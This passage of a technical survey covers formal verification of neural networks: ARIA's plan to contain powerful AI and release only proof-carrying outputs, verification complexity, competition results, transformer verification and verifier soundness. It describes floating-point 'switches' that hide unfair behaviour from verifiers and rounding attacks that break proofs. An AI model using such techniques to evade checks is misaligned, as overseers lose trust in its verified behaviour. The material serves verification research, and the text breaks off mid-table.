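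A customer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine they bought. The machine could contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification, and a chatbot's users can't see which network is answering them. Ammann lists this as an open problem and suggests that cryptography and supply-chain security may help.

ARIA's programme has changed course. It first aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", which would check its actions against a specification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved so fast that training specialised ones was no longer worthwhile. The programme moved towards tools for verifying software and hardware, with a verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a possible first demonstration. Ammann, his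 successor, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the initial focus.

By 2026, Dalrymple had stopped proposing to prove that a powerful AI is safe. He instead planned to contain the AI and let out only products that come with proofs, such as software or small neural networks that each do one thing. He estimates that tasks with a precise specification and a single correct answer generate 5 to 12 percent of GDP. Requiring a single answer prevents the AI from choosing among acceptable solutions to serve some other purpose. The estimate supports the argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a restricted system could not compete with generally capable AI. The talk describes verified software as welcome, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

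SMT-based verifiers can handle small networks like those in this plan, provided that someone can write their specifications. So far, the large-scale proofs AI systems have written about programs concern ordinary software, not learned weights. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

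## How far the search scales

The largest network in the Fairify experiments had 318 neurons. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The two figures are hard to compare because each VGG16 query covers changes to a single photograph, while Fairify is meant to cover every applicant a bank could have. The difficulty of a query depends less on the size of the network than on how many inputs can vary, how far they vary, and how many neurons could then be either active or inactive.

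### Why the worst case is hard

A neuron is unstable if it can be either active or inactive on the inputs considered. With n unstable neurons, a solver may face 2ⁿ cases, and a second copy of the network doubles n. Better case splitting cannot remove this growth altogether, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, SAT ReLU, does so deliberately. It turns random formulas such as

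(a or not b or c) and (not a or b or d) and …

into networks with one hidden layer. One input between 0 and 1 represents each variable. For the first clause, a neuron can compute ReLU(b − a − c). If all variables are 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Two more neurons per variable can compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The counterexample query then asks for an input that makes all these terms zero, and any solution is a way to make the whole formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody has found a method that is.

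*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard in this sense even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Networks built from puzzles are contrived, but *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that random noise in the weights does not remove the difficulty.

The number of inputs matters as much as the number of neurons. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider a network with d inputs and ℓ layers (counting the output layer) of at most n neurons each. The number of regions on which such a network is linear grows at most in proportion to

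n^((ℓ−1)d)

A verifier could check the regions one by one. Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles. In the bound on the number of regions, the number of neurons is only the base, while the numbers of inputs and layers are in the exponent. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions if it has two inputs. With 13 inputs, as in the census data, the limit is about 8 × 10¹⁵, and with 100 or more it is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

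These are worst cases, and real queries are often much easier. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 SAT ReLU puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### Bounds instead of cases

General SMT solvers treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases. The leading verifiers first try to avoid the choice by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's sum s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

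αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α.

Consider the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −1 and 3. Its output is x limited to the range from 0 to 1, so y is never above 1. Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1.2. Interval bounds put the first neuron between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so they only show that y is at most 3. With straight lines, the calculation is:

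1. The first neuron's sum runs from −1 to 3, so its output is at most 0.75(x + 1).
2. The second neuron's output is at least α(x − 1). The network subtracts it, so this lower line is the one that matters.
3. Together, y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − α(x − 1) = (0.75 − α)x + 0.75 + α.

With α = 0 the largest value of this expression is 3, with α = 1 it is 2, and with α = 0.75 it is 1.5. Every choice gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust α without risking a false proof. α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, adjusts α with the same gradient methods that developers use to train networks. In a deeper network, it replaces neurons with lines layer by layer, starting from the output, until only the inputs are left.

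Linear bounds can settle some queries without splitting them into cases. In the first section's example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, an SMT solver checked four cases. The linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs are 0.5(x + 1) and 0.5(1 − x), which add up to 1, so they prove y ≤ 1 directly.

Other verifiers, including CORA and PyRAT, use zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set by a centre plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a framework for fairness certificates, lists the steps: describe the allowed inputs as a zonotope, push it through the network, and check whether the result satisfies the specification. Neurons that depend on the same input share these numbers, so a zonotope can keep track of how they vary together. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10, it equals 5 + 5e, with e between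 −1 and 1. Then a = ReLU(x) is 5 + 5e and b = ReLU(x + 1) is 6 + 5e, so a − b is exactly −1. Fairify's interval bounds allowed anything from −11 to 9. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that zonotopes are exact for stable ReLUs and need an approximation only for unstable ones.

These calculations consist mostly of multiplying tables of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly, but the tables can be too large for a GPU's memory. VGG16's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons and its input has 150,528 values. A table with a coefficient for every pair of neuron and input value would take about 1.9 terabytes, whereas the GPU that α,β-CROWN used in the competition had 24 gigabytes of memory. The verifier therefore has to use the fact that each neuron in this layer depends on only a few pixels. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with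 Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies GPU memory as the practical limit on bound propagation and adapts two techniques from the training of large models that divide the tables among several processors.

### Branch and bound

In the example above, the best linear bound is 1.5, which is not enough to prove y ≤ 1.2. Branch and bound resolves this by splitting the problem. Fukuda and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

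1. Compute bounds for the whole problem, and stop if they prove the specification.
2. Otherwise, check whether the suspected violation is real by running the network on it. If it is, stop.
3. If it isn't, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive.
4. Repeat for each subproblem until all are proved or one contains a real violation.

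Suppose we split on the first neuron. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, so the second neuron is also inactive and y is 0. If it is active, x lies between 0 and 3, and y = x − ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x − α(x − 1). Setting α = 1 makes this upper bound 1. Both subproblems therefore satisfy y ≤ 1.2, and the verifier has a proof after one split.

Verifiers choose which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bounds, much as SABRE does for pairs of runs. They can take this estimate from the bound calculation they have already done, where each unstable neuron contributes its own term.

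In the example, splitting the neuron also narrows the range of x. A neuron deep in the network depends on many inputs, so assuming that it is active doesn't narrow any single input's range. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for a way of using such assumptions anyway. If a subproblem assumes that a sum s is at least zero, then βs is also at least zero for any β ≥ 0, and therefore

y ≤ y + βs

The verifier computes an upper bound on the right-hand side and looks for the β that makes this bound smallest. As with α, every allowed β gives a valid bound.

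Verifiers can also split the inputs, as Fairify does. PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks. With two inputs, halving each range ten times produces about a million cells, but a verifier can skip most of them when bounds on a larger cell are enough to decide the property there. With 3,072 inputs, halving each range just once produces 2^3072 cells, far too many to check, but a small box around one image may leave only a few dozen unstable neurons to split.

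A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every exact solution satisfies but some approximate solutions do not. Let z₁ be 1 if the first neuron in the example is active and 0 otherwise, and define z₂ the same way for the second. The second neuron is active only if x > 1, and then the first is active too, so z₂ ≤ z₁. Without this cut, a relaxation that allows fractional values might use z₁ = 0.2 and z₂ = 0.7. Brix and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN derives cuts from subproblems it has already proved and uses them in the others. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also give the problem to an exact optimiser that handles variables like z₁ directly.

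Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, which does not split, gives some idea of what splitting contributes. In the competition's regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to its 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so splitting does not account for the whole gap. Still, finding violations seems to require much less machinery than proving there are none. Fairify's results, 22 violations and no complete proofs, also fit this pattern.

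### What NeuralSAT keeps of SMT solving

NeuralSAT searches through combinations of logical cases as SMT solvers do, but checks each one by propagating bounds through the network instead of using general arithmetic.

1. NeuralSAT introduces a true-or-false variable for each unstable neuron, meaning "active" or "inactive".
2. It picks a neuron and sets its variable.
3. It computes new bounds. Some other neurons may now be stable, which sets their variables too.
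4. If the bounds rule out any violation, it works out which of its choices were responsible and adds a rule that forbids this combination.
5. It goes back and tries another combination that satisfies all the rules.

The added rules distinguish this from plain branch and bound. Suppose NeuralSAT finds that no violation is possible when neuron 3 is active and neuron 7 is inactive, whatever the states of the other neurons. It then adds the rule "neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 7 is active". With 50 unstable neurons, this excludes a quarter of the 2⁵⁰ patterns, including many in parts of the search that NeuralSAT has not reached yet. The cuts in α,β-CROWN express the same kind of fact in the form of an inequality, here z₃ ≤ z₇, so the two approaches have become more similar.

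NeuralSAT came fourth of 13 tools in the regular track and decided 2,637 of 3,373 instances, while α,β-CROWN decided 3,164. NeuralSAT was not tuned for individual benchmarks, unlike many other tools, so the difference might be smaller on a new network.

### Results by inputs, region and size

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks, using the figures that Ladner and colleagues report.

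| Benchmark | Inputs | Region covered | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | whole input box | 17,000–67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| cersyve | 2–6 | whole state space | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | 5,376 | tiny camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | box around one image | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
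| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | box around one image | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | one pixel to all pixels of one image | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | each pixel by 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,288 | each pixel by 1 to 15 levels | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters predicts these results poorly. The largest network in TLL Verify Bench has about a thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN decided every instance over the whole input box. That network has only two inputs, and many of its weights are zero.

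Benchmarks with thousands of inputs cover only small regions of the input space. In MetaRoom, a network has to recognise an object while the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which changes each pixel very little. Each VGG16 specification takes one image and lets anywhere from one to all of its pixels vary. The 18 proofs are an achievement for the software, because even one pass through such a network involves a lot of computation. But like any local robustness proof, they leave the rest of the input space unverified.

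The designers removed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet images that simple bound propagation could verify, so the success rates would be higher on an unfiltered set.

The traffic-sign networks are binarised, so most of their weights and many of their intermediate values are −1 or 1. They need little compute to run in a car, but they are hard to bound because they replace the ReLU with a sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If a neuron's sum can be slightly negative or slightly positive, its output can be −1 or 1, however small the box is. A ReLU would output nearly zero in both cases. No tool proved any of the 45 specifications. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations and Vibecheck found 22.

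Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Its designers took existing networks and rewrote stable neurons as unstable ones without changing what the network computes. For example, if a neuron's sum s always lies between 1 and 3, its output is s, which equals

2 + ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s)

Both new neurons are unstable, so a solver has two possible splits where it had none before. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still decided all 120 instances, while NeuralSAT decided 108 and PyRAT 94. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

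Vibecheck came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the known techniques, including linear bounds, zonotopes and branch and bound on a GPU. It decided 3,108 instances in the regular track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. Vibecheck ran out of time on 42 CIFAR-100 instances and 22 TinyImageNet instances, while α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 40 and 23. These similar counts suggest that the remaining difficulty lies more in the methods the tools share than in the quality of either program.

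### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make verification easier by changing how they train a network. Certified training computes bounds during training and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. This tends to make the network more robust and its bounds tighter. CertiFair uses a penalty based on the same idea, which made complete fairness proofs possible for a small network.

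Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested how far the search scales for image classifiers. He trained six convolutional networks with a recent certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on each network with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and change per pixel | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
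| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or about 5 percent, which can be enough to hide which network is better. The standard network in the first row is robust on at least 66.04 percent of the images, and on at most 72.62 percent if every check that timed out would eventually have ended in a proof. For the wide network, the range is 60.28 to 74.61 percent. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, although the verifier proved it robust on fewer images.

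The networks trained for larger changes had fewer timeouts, even though their boxes are four times as wide in every direction. The stronger training probably left them with fewer unstable neurons. It also made them much less accurate, and they classify only about 57 percent of unchanged images correctly.

Kaulen turned 60 of these checks into a competition benchmark, deliberately including many hard ones. α,β-CROWN had already failed to decide 18 of the 60 within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN decided the most checks, 38, with 27 proofs and 11 violations. Vibecheck decided 33, and no other tool decided more than 20.

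Training a network to be easier to verify therefore raises the limit but doesn't remove it. It also requires control over training, which an auditor who receives a finished network doesn't have.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain operations that ReLU networks lack. An attention layer compares pieces of the input (tokens) by multiplying values computed from one token by values computed from another. Both factors vary with the input, so their product is not linear even when every neuron is stable. A softmax then turns the comparisons into weights. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation and so introduces a square root.

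*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the parts of a transformer that are hard for a solver to handle. It replaces softmax with a piecewise-linear alternative and removes layer normalisation, building on evidence that models like GPT-2 lose little when developers remove it and retrain briefly. The multiplications in attention remain, and an SMT solver needs nonlinear arithmetic to represent them, which is much slower than linear arithmetic.

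The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are small but still hard to verify. They have two or three layers, compared with 12 in the smallest GPT-2, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a form that becomes linear after training. Each specification allows every pixel of one image to change by up to 1/255. With a limit of 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck proved 111 and PyRAT proved 70.

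A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this benchmark could not have exposed wrong proofs because its designers had removed nearly all instances with a known counterexample. A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. On CIFAR-100, where some instances have known counterexamples, ACT proved only 35 specifications and α,β-CROWN proved 127. This makes 123 the safer measure of what verifiers can do.

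Researchers mostly verify parts of language models. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) certifies a single attention head along one direction of its output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers small boxes around the embeddings of a given input, for models ranging from a transformer with 1,218 parameters to GPT-2 small with 124 million. Members of the NeuralSAT team are developing ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values designed for large GPT models.

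Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify individual layers of GPT-2 and of several models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Researchers often explain a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, and then studying the imitation. Ladner and Althoff ask whether the imitation stays close to the real layer when someone rephrases the text. Their specification is

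|original(h) − imitation(h)| ≤ δ for every h in a region H

where h is the layer's input and the inequality holds for each output value. This is an equivalence query, like the one for an old and a retrained lending network. The verifier combines the two networks into one that outputs their difference, and repeats the query with different values of δ to find the smallest one it can prove.

For an early layer of GPT-2, the provable gap δ was usually below 1, comparable to how much the model's own values change when a sentence is rephrased. The gap was larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only reason. Training the imitation with the verifier in mind reduced the provable gap by about 90 percent at one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features (the concepts people read off the imitation) provably stayed among the top 20.

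These proofs don't yet combine into a proof about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff constructed the region H for each layer from sample inputs, because current verifiers' bounds become useless when a set of inputs is propagated through the entire network. They propose to verify each block separately and then check that every possible output of one block lies within the region proved for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the region was about five times too small for this.

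Proving a property of every possible text is harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of texts, such as those that follow a given grammar.

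### Tree ensembles

Banks often use tree ensembles instead of neural networks for data about applicants. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the score is above 6, and outputs a number. The ensemble adds up these numbers. An SMT formula can represent the ensemble exactly, without straight-line approximations, because every test is a simple comparison and every tree's output is a constant.

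For example, two trees can reproduce the decisions of the lender's network:

- Tree 1 gives 1 if the score is above 6, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 1.5 if the applicant is in group 1 and the score is above 4, and 0 otherwise.

The lender approves an applicant if the sum is positive. Two applicants with the same score get the same answers to both questions about the score, so a fairness query has only three cases: scores up to 4, scores above 4 and up to 6, and scores above 6. In the second case the sums are −1 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1, so the solver returns SAT.

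The two-copy encoding takes relatively little computation for trees because the copies can get different results only on tests of the protected attribute. A proof also doesn't require pruning inactive neurons. Dividing the input space still helps, because many tests have the same result for every input in a small region.

An exact encoding does not make the search easy, however. A hundred trees with eight possible results each allow 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, as many as the activation patterns of 300 ReLU neurons. Many of these combinations are contradictory, but tree ensembles, like ReLU networks, can encode Boolean satisfiability problems. One small tree per clause outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum equals the number of clauses only if the whole formula is true. As far as anyone knows, verifying tree ensembles therefore also takes exponential time in the worst case.

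### Whole-domain queries with two copies

Fairify's queries cover a large input region and compare two runs, and both make the search harder. The second copy of the network may be the smaller problem. The two applicants in a basic fairness query share all unprotected attributes, so only 12 of the census inputs can vary once we fix the two values of the protected attribute. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons then has at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ linear regions. Two copies have 200 neurons but the same 12 varying inputs, which raises the limit to about 6.5 × 10¹⁸. This is an increase of about 5,400 times, far below the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ obtained by counting every combination of active and inactive neurons.

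Global robustness lacks this advantage. All of the second input's values can differ slightly from the first's, so the number of free inputs also doubles, and the limit is roughly the square of the limit for one copy. A fairness query with a tolerance on every numerical attribute falls in between. This is one reason to expect basic fairness, and equivalence of two networks on the same input, to scale better than global robustness.

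The size of the region is harder to overcome. The competition's two benchmarks that cover a whole input space have two to six inputs. FairQuant also did much better on the largest Compas network, which has six inputs, than on a far smaller census network with 13.

Replacing Z3 with a modern verifier would reduce the time per cell. At Fairify's speed, checking all 16,000 cells of the census network AC1 would take about 12 days. α,β-CROWN takes about two seconds to prove a typical ACAS Xu specification, which also involves one small network but has only five inputs. At that speed, AC1 would take nine hours. The comparison is rough because the two tasks are not equally hard, but it suggests that complete coverage of the smaller fairness networks is realistic. A verifier that divides cells only where necessary could also need far fewer of them.

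A faster solver would not be enough for image classifiers. Even if two images had to match in everything except one protected feature, thousands of pixels could still vary over their full range. A query over two copies of the network remains feasible in a small box around a known image, where most neurons are stable. For larger regions, a proof has to come from the network's design, such as weights that guarantee monotonicity or an architecture that never uses the protected input.

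## How far a proof can be trusted

Anyone can check a SAT verdict in milliseconds by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT verdict has no counterexample to run, so accepting it means assuming that the verifier is correct. Leading verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have about 20,000 lines of code each (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*). Accepting an UNSAT verdict also means assuming that the deployed network behaves as the formula describes, and both assumptions have failed in practice.

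### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers reason about a network as if its weights and neuron values were real numbers. Computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but the next one it can represent is 16,777,218. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the consequences with a short sum:

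2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. A computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and works from left to right gets 0, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 down to 2²⁴. It gets 1 if it uses 64-bit floating-point numbers or subtracts before adding the 1.

A neuron can compute this sum, which makes it possible to hide behaviour from a verifier. Let d be the result, and suppose a lender uses the network

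y = ReLU(x + ReLU(2p − 2d) − 5) − 1

In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the inner ReLU is zero for both groups and the network is fair. A solver that uses exact arithmetic, such as Z3, would correctly return UNSAT. But if a computer calculates d as 0, the formula becomes y = ReLU(x + 2p − 5) − 1, which is the unfair network from the earlier sections.

Szász and colleagues built switches of this kind into a network that classifies MNIST digits. The network normally classifies 98.11 percent of the test images correctly, but only 0.11 percent when the switch is on. Some switches respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers, and seemingly harmless settings can change that order. With one such switch, the network's accuracy on a graphics processor was 0.11 percent when images were processed one at a time and 98.11 percent when they were processed in groups of ten.

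All ten verifier configurations tested on these networks, including the β-CROWN method used in α,β-CROWN, missed the switch that responds to 32-bit or 64-bit precision. They also missed the hardest order-based switch, although it never came on in any of the experiment's eight computing setups. Ordinary training is unlikely to put a weight of 16 million next to a weight of 1, so these attacks matter mainly when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive, for instance to pass a fairness audit.

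Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with, as Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the commercial optimiser Gurobi, in three steps:

1. Take an image for which MIPVerify proves the network robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
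2. Find the image in the surrounding box for which the network comes closest to changing its label.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors change the label.

They tried this with 64 images and five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, and refuted MIPVerify's proof in 82 of the 320 combinations. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these. The rate would be much lower for ordinary images, because the first step brings each image to the edge of what MIPVerify can prove.

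Verifiers with looser bounds have some protection, because their bounds leave a gap that can absorb small rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier with such bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN when they designed the network's weights themselves.

### Margins and exact arithmetic

One precaution is to require a safety margin, so that the specification still holds if every output is slightly wrong. This works well for the rule that the lender must approve everyone with a score of at least 7, because the original lender's network gives these applicants an output of at least 1, far more than any plausible rounding error. However, Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing. An attacker can choose weights that magnify the rounding error, so the verifier needs a proven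 limit on that error.

A margin is harder to add to individual fairness. Suppose a fair network's decision depends on a continuous credit score. At the cut-off, two applicants who differ only in their group both have an output of exactly zero, so an error in either output could give them different decisions. Every such network would therefore fail a requirement with a margin, even a network that ignores the applicant's group.

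When the scores are whole numbers, the lender's original network runs without rounding error. Its weights are whole numbers too, so every value in the calculation is a small whole number that floating-point arithmetic represents exactly. A proof for these scores therefore also holds for the network as the computer runs it.

Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, but developers can get a similar effect by quantising the network. Jia and Rinard suggest making every neuron's output a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁, provided the bias is too. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ removes the error.

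Another solution, from Szász and colleagues, is to fix the precision and the order of operations in the deployed network and have the verifier follow them exactly. They prove that interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network. But changing the hardware or the software library could invalidate the proof.

### Tolerances on counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples close to a decision boundary. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the query's conditions by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a query with no solution can have one when its conditions are relaxed.

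A small tolerance can change the answer to a fairness query. The network y = ReLU(x − 5) − 1 is fair because its output depends only on the applicant's score x, not on the applicant's group. The query requires both applicants to have the same score. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on that condition, a tool could submit scores of 5.99995 and 6.00005 as a counterexample, because the network refuses the first applicant and approves the second. The tolerance in effect replaces basic fairness with relaxed fairness, which no network can satisfy if its decision depends on a continuous score. One tool could prove the original specification while another submitted this pair, and a competition that allowed the tolerance would have to accept both answers.

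In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They ran the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks stored in the standard ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange). There were three possible outcomes:

- **The input and output meet the query's conditions exactly.** The counterexample earns full points, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong.
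- **The input meets the conditions exactly, but the output misses them by up to 0.0001.** The counterexample earns full points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof.
- **Anything else.** The counterexample is invalid.

In the second case, two contradictory answers can still both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Their reference run uses floating-point numbers, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might pass on one computer and fail on another. The tolerance is also absolute, which makes it loose for a network whose outputs are all tiny.

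### Bugs in verifiers

The 2026 competition penalised NeuralSAT for 94 results in the regular track, nnenum for 58 and α,β-CROWN for one. Each tool gave more than 1,300 correct answers. The published counts combine two kinds of failure. A tool may report a proof although a valid counterexample exists, or it may report a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, which may only mean that it wrote the counterexample file incorrectly. The figure of 94 is therefore an upper limit on the number of false proofs that the competition exposed in NeuralSAT.

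Agate, an early prototype, had the most penalties, with 955. It received credit for 254 proofs but no violations, which suggests that missing or invalid counterexamples caused many of its penalties.

The counts could also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample. PyRAT and Vibecheck had no penalties, but some of their proofs could still be wrong. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark on which no tool had found a counterexample. The proofs turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

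In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) test verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. They train each network to misclassify a chosen point near the edge of a box of inputs and to classify the rest of the box correctly. They then run strong attacks and keep only the counterexamples that the attacks fail to find. The benchmark has 26 small networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks they examined more closely, moving a counterexample by less than 0.001 was enough on average to correct the label, although the boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

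Any proof that a verifier reports for one of these 206 instances is false. The tests exposed errors in three of the four verifiers:

| Verifier | Where it reported false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 instances with average pooling | error in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | the same 10 instances | error in the same library |
| Marabou (2023 version) | 29 instances with tanh activations or transformers | unknown, possibly its use of Gurobi |
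| PyRAT | none | – |

Two leading verifiers shared an error, so their agreement on a proof was weaker evidence than it appeared. The error was in a library's handling of average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with its average. When neighbouring patches did not lie exactly side by side, the library computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the error.

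None of the verifiers reported a false proof on the 137 instances that used only fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs. This is encouraging for fairness, since the networks in Fairify's experiments are of this kind. But the verifiers reached no verdict on most of these instances within 100 seconds, so those runs could not have revealed a false proof.

In 2025, VNN-COMP adopted a version of SoundnessBench in which every instance had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably pointed to a bug (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

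### Differences between the verified and the deployed network

A correct proof may not apply to the trained network if the solver checked a different version of it. Fairify rebuilds each trained network as a Python function before it calls Z3, and a mistake in the rebuilt version, such as two input columns in the wrong order, would affect every verdict. Heuristic pruning changes the network further, and tools such as PyFair merge two copies of the network into one.

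Most other verifiers read an ONNX file. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that converting a network to ONNX is still largely manual and that nobody verifies the result. The format is also ambiguous. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence without a mathematical definition, and an ONNX file does not specify the order of additions. The software that runs the file may also fuse layers or choose among several algorithms for the same operation. Roy and colleagues add that people sometimes don't record which version of ONNX they used, although the meaning of a query depends on it.

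Verifiers simplify networks, usually by merging always-active neurons with the next layer. The merged layer is equivalent to the original layers in exact arithmetic but rounds differently. Jia and Rinard used this difference to make the verifier CROWN give a wrong result.

A basic safeguard is to run the original and the converted network on many inputs and compare the outputs. This would quickly expose swapped columns or a missing bias. It could easily miss a difference that affects only a few inputs, which is also why testing can't replace a proof.

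The comparison should include the software around the network. For example, a bank might rescale incomes before passing them to the network, and an error in the rescaling would make the proof cover the wrong range of applicants. For image recognition, Cordeiro and colleagues cite a result by Cidon and colleagues in which accuracy differed by 6 percent once the comparison included the camera and image processing.

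### What a proof certificate contains

A verifier can support an UNSAT verdict with a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such certificates to Marabou. Each certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. Each leaf contains a list of numbers that the checker uses to confirm that the case is impossible.

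By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, it is always possible to multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Finding the numbers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Consider again the rule that the lender must approve everyone with a score of at least 7. Let s be the neuron's sum and h its output. The query contains the equations s = x + 2p − 5 and y = h − 1, and the limits x ≥ 7, p ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0. The certificate has one split and two leaves:

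| Case | Equations to add up | Sum of the equations | Largest possible left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive: s ≤ 0 and h = 0 | s = x + 2p − 5 | s − x − 2p + 5 = 0 | 0 − 7 − 0 + 5 = −2 |
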